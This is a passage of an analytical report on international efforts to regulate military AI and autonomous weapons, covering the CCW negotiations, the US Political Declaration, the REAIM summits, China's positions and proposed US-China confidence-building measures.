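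Long and Xu agree with their government on the CCW as the forum, on a ban limited to fully autonomous weapons, and on protecting legitimate military and civilian uses. Their ban is slightly wider than China's, but they go much further on enforcement. China's 2025 paper refers to national responsibility, dialogue and exchanges of experience, but does not propose binding verification, investigations of unlawful killings or a UN centre for AI. Long and Xu also call for more openness about weapons reviews than China practises. According to the Lieber Institute, China, like other major powers, reveals very little about its reviews.

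### The draft text and the General Assembly votes

From 2024 the Dutch chair of the GGE led work on a "rolling text", a draft of possible treaty elements that states revised at each session. By 2025 it combined prohibitions with regulations, as the ICRC had recommended. It would have banned weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and required human judgement and control appropriate to the context. This wording combined "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, but did not settle how much control a particular attack would need.

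Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries took that position.

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report includes an agreed description of LAWS, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report understates the progress of the discussions but is a good enough foundation for negotiations.

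The General Assembly was more enthusiastic. In November 2025, 156 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution urging the GGE to complete its work. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. On 29 October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution asking the CCW to move to negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, and nine states abstained. Such resolutions cannot oblige the CCW to act.

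### The Seventh Review Conference

States were considering two main proposals when the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed finishing a draft by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the two years.

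Neither proposal survived. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority made one concession after another. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, but this is the most detailed account available. By the early hours of 21 November, a "protocol" had become "an instrument", which need not be binding. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The final text omits both phrases and asks states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

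They have until 2028 to do so. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", although she conceded that the glass might be half empty. The mandate leaves a treaty possible because, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the rules that states propose could be binding or optional.

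Russia was the most obstructive state. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates were looking for a compromise, but the United States was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The dispute is therefore not simply between a West that wants strict rules and a China that resists them.

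The result also weakens Long and Xu's case for a narrow ban. They expected states to reject a treaty that covered too many weapons, but the seven countries' proposal did not specify any prohibitions (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Russia refused to accept a mandate to negotiate before states had decided what to ban. A narrower definition might have reassured some governments, but it would not have met Russia's objection.

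States that want binding rules could now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine treaty did in the 1990s, and adopt the ICRC's bans without Russian or American consent. But China would probably stay out because of its attachment to the CCW. The treaty would also not bind the United States, whose refusal or withdrawal Long and Xu had advised China to prepare for.

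## The US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States wrote voluntary rules for military AI and asked other governments to adopt them, while resisting a binding treaty in Geneva. It presented these rules, the Political Declaration, on 16 February 2023 at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, and began implementing them that November with 45 other governments.

### What the Declaration asks of states

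The Declaration lists ten measures. Among other things, the endorsing states agree that they should:

- take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of military AI lawful;
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, including weapons;
- train users to understand a system's limits, so that they do not approve its suggestions by reflex;
- give each system a well-defined use and test it throughout its life;
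- build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the declaration's measures apply to everything from weapons and intelligence to payroll and promotions. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration. It adds no legal obligations, bans no weapon, sets no minimum human role in an attack and does not mention nuclear weapons.

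The United States itself had to change little to follow the Declaration. The measure on reducing unintended bias closely follows one of the Defense Department's ethical principles, and Steene and Jenks cite the reviews that Directive 3000.09 already required as an example of senior oversight.

The Political Declaration has almost nothing on checking compliance. Endorsing states promise to announce their commitment and to "release appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each state decides what is appropriate. Under another measure, states should use development methods and data sources that their own defence personnel can audit. Steene and Jenks stress that outsiders gain no right to audit them.

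One measure in the Declaration, its advice on safeguards, overlaps with Long and Xu's proposed ban, which covers only weapons that nobody can stop. A state that followed this advice would probably not build such a weapon. But the Declaration mentions switching a system off only as an example of a safeguard, and other states could not check whether a system had an off switch.

### Washington's retreat

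The launch statement, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), lists mostly European countries and American allies, along with others such as Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Singapore. It does not list China or Russia. By March 2024, 54 countries had endorsed the declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At that month's meeting, the department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsers planned three working groups.

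Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepts "any lawful use" of the technology. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) claims that the country sets the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" but does not mention the Declaration.

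CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says that 54 countries besides the United States still support the Declaration, and suggests that Trump and Xi could refresh its principles and have their militaries work out the details.

A dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers shows how much such pledges depend on domestic policy. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic insisted that the Defense Department not use its Claude model to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Common Dreams reported that the government threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that the company's chief executive still refused to give way. The Pentagon then carried out the threat, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

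None of this violated the Declaration, which prohibits neither use. But a government that rejects a supplier's limits on lawful uses is unlikely to accept much further restriction from a voluntary declaration.

### The three REAIM outcomes

The Netherlands and South Korea founded REAIM, South Korea and Singapore hosted the second summit, and Spain hosted the third. The process is Western in that American allies started it and most endorsers of its latest text are European, but it is not an American project. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe it as led by middle powers from the outset, and China has sent delegations.

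The 2023 Call to Action is the only outcome that both China and the United States endorsed. Its signatories promised to develop and use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. At the summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary for arms control, invited all states to join in putting international norms into practice. More than 50 countries endorsed the Call, which was so general that it required very little of China or the United States.

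The 2024 Blueprint for Action went further, with twenty actions on AI's effects on peace and security, its responsible use, and its future governance. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States. China refused, mainly because of language on keeping people involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security.

This objection is puzzling, because two months later Xi agreed with Biden that people should control those decisions. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. China did not vote against the resolution, but RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained. China seems to accept the principle in a statement with the United States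 but not in multilateral texts. Long and Xu suggest starting with autonomous nuclear weapons, but their own government might resist a multilateral rule.

The Blueprint offered little guidance on how to carry out its actions. Carnegie Council (2024) reported that participants in Seoul agreed the debates had been too general and abstract. The third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, was meant to fix this.

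REAIM's outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, is more practical. It asks states to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, test systems for defined uses, keep audit trails, report incidents and consider appointing a senior official for responsible AI. It also says that software that helps commanders make decisions should support human judgement rather than replace it, and warns that AI may improve faster than the methods for checking its reliability.

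Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit endorsed the Pathways at first. The list of endorsing states in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. It includes Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal, but not China or the United States. RSIS notes that the text left out three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's expert commission: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts.

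The closest thing to an official American explanation for staying away from the Pathways is the United States' late-2025 *Explanation of vote* on a UN resolution. It rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" but welcomed engagement outside the UN. Since REAIM is outside the UN, this does not explain why Washington stayed away. Just Security describes a wider loss of interest in building international norms, which fits better.

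China's official account of the summit, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, also gives no reason for not signing. It repeats China's support for human control and for the UN "playing its due role". Jin Liang, a reporter at the Beijing Daily, gave several reasons: "responsible use" was too vague, the text did nothing to offset the lead of countries that had started early, and China needed room to develop its own systems. Jin does not speak for the government, but the last reason is close to Long and Xu's advice to keep building military AI.

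### Comparison with Long and Xu

Long and Xu wrote before the Declaration and REAIM existed, so they never compared their proposal with either. The texts differ on nearly every basic point.

| | Long and Xu's proposal | Political Declaration | REAIM outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | All military AI | All military AI |
| Legal force | Binding on states that join the protocol | None | None |
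| Verification | Binding, with an emphasis on investigating unlawful killings | None; states release what they consider appropriate | None; states may share information |
| Forum | CCW | Meetings of endorsing states, which stopped in 2025 | Summits of states, companies and researchers |

The difference in coverage matters most for software that recommends targets to an officer. Long and Xu's protocol would not cover it, because a person approves each attack, but the Declaration and the Pathways do, and they call for testing and training. Both voluntary texts would allow a fully autonomous weapon that passed its tests and legal review, but a ban would not.

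A state can support both kinds of rule. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed the Pathways and were also among the seven countries that proposed negotiating a protocol in Geneva in November 2026. Pakistan, the first country to call for a ban, endorsed the Pathways too.

The Pathways come closest to Long and Xu on accountability. They suggest that states use digital forensics, documentation and clear investigation procedures to make it easier to establish responsibility. The investigators Long and Xu propose would need such records, but under the Pathways each state keeps its own and does not have to share them.

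### Speed, breadth and the Chinese criticism

Voluntary rules can spread quickly. Forty-five states besides the United States endorsed the Declaration within nine months, while parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a protocol. Horowitz and Kahn warn that slow UN negotiations could become disconnected from what armies are doing. They argue that states are meanwhile deploying AI under haphazard policies, or none, with little chance to learn from one another.

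Such rules can also attract a broad range of countries. When the Declaration had 49 endorsers, they came from all five of the UN's regional groups, according to Lawfare. Unlike a ban, the rules can help a small army buying its first target-recognition software, which could copy another country's tests or legal review instead of inventing its own.

But governments can sign voluntary rules quickly partly because they can easily drop them later. Long and Xu worried that the United States might join a treaty and then leave. A state usually has to give formal notice before leaving one, whereas the Declaration's meetings simply stopped.

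Jin makes a different criticism. In Jin's account, China believes the REAIM framework could entrench Western technological dominance and limit developing countries' autonomy, while the United States uses the language of responsibility to pressure its rivals.

The Declaration's origins give this some support. A country that persuades others to adopt its existing practices has to change little itself, and rich states can more easily afford rigorous testing. Yet the texts do not stop any country from acquiring military AI, and the Pathways call for help for developing countries and recognise "existing asymmetries". Jin also complains that the principles are too vague to bind anyone. If so, they can do little to hold back China, which is itself one of the two leading AI powers. American chip controls are much better evidence of an attempt to preserve a lead.

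### Military AI at the General Assembly

China would rather have the UN write the rules. The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN themselves in December 2024 by sponsoring General Assembly resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than LAWS. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on LAWS a year earlier, and take this as a sign that states have less developed positions on the wider subject.

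The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 recommended a dedicated process on military AI. It also recorded a concern that initiatives outside the UN, such as the Declaration and REAIM, could fragment the work. In December the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States opposed this resolution after supporting the 2024 one (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). China neither opposed it nor abstained.

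In its 2025 submission, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged all countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It proposed testing systems according to their risk and training people to use them. China's November 2025 arms control white paper repeated the demand for human control and called for an international framework. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) expects Beijing to participate more actively in shaping such rules while avoiding constraints on its own forces.

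Ambassador Shen Jian took the same position when the exchanges opened on 15 June 2026. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he called military AI an irreversible trend and asked for a consensus-based framework with universal participation. The 2025 submission proposes no way to check compliance, and the published summary of Shen's speech does not mention one.

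China otherwise calls, similarly to REAIM, for lawful use, human responsibility, testing and training. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that the Chinese and American positions are "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit". Beijing may therefore care more about the choice of forum than about the principles, because it would have more influence over a universal framework than over a text that American allies draft.

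### Confidence-building without inspectors

The Pathways list voluntary confidence-building measures. States could share their national policies and methods of legal review, hold joint tabletop exercises, visit one another's research centres and set up crisis communication channels. Long and Xu's call for states to exchange experience of weapons reviews would fit easily into this list.

American and Chinese scholars have made more specific proposals. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication from that dialogue, Sisson proposed ways to decide which dangers to address first, and three other participants responded.

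One of them, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, saw much the same obstacles to verification as Long and Xu. He therefore suggested steps that do not depend on inspectors:

- agree on a common list of AI failures and incidents;
- exchange testing principles and documents, but not code;
- announce peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems;
- set a standard procedure for contacting the other side when an AI system has unintended effects;
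- require a person to authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua also wanted agreed red lines, advance notice of deployments and reports after operations. He warned that human control is often a formality, in which people have little real chance to intervene. Supporters of meaningful human control have raised the same problem.

Qi's proposal is the most precise. In the Tsinghua report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he recommends a hotline used only to find out whether a dangerous AI incident is real or faked, and local or spreading. The two sides would quickly exchange a few facts, including when the incident happened, what it affected and what they were doing to contain it, and leave blame for later.

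CNAS illustrates how this could work with a collision between two autonomous ships. Suppose a Chinese drone ship rams an American one, and Washington cannot tell whether this is an attack or a software fault. Beijing calls to say that the navigation system has failed and that it is ordering all ships with the same software back to port. The Americans cannot inspect the software, but they can watch whether the ships turn around, which would be a good reason to wait, or whether more of them approach, which would be a good reason to disbelieve the call.

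The hotline helps here because both governments want to avoid an accidental war and each can check the other's explanation against what happens next. Advance notice of a drone exercise works similarly, since radar can show whether the swarm appears where and when the other side said it would. But a government could also announce an exercise to disguise preparations for an attack.

Kahl's rule on human authorisation is harder to check, because an observer cannot see who approved a shot. The two militaries might still follow it to avoid a war that neither wanted. Long and Xu's ban would be harder to enforce, since a state might gain an advantage by breaking it secretly and would have no reason to report the violation. Confidence-building measures can therefore reduce the danger from accidents but do little to enforce a ban.

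Analysts disagree about how much trust the measures require. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way forward, while Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of the dialogue to mutual interest. The hotline supports the second view, because governments that distrust each other can still want to know whether a collision was an accident.

Official talks may now take up some of these ideas. Xiao and colleagues report that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. But in the same publication, Sun advises the two countries to build on principles they already share rather than rush into substantive military talks, because verification remains difficult and they lack trust in each other. If they follow that advice, Kahl's and Qi's more detailed proposals will have to wait.
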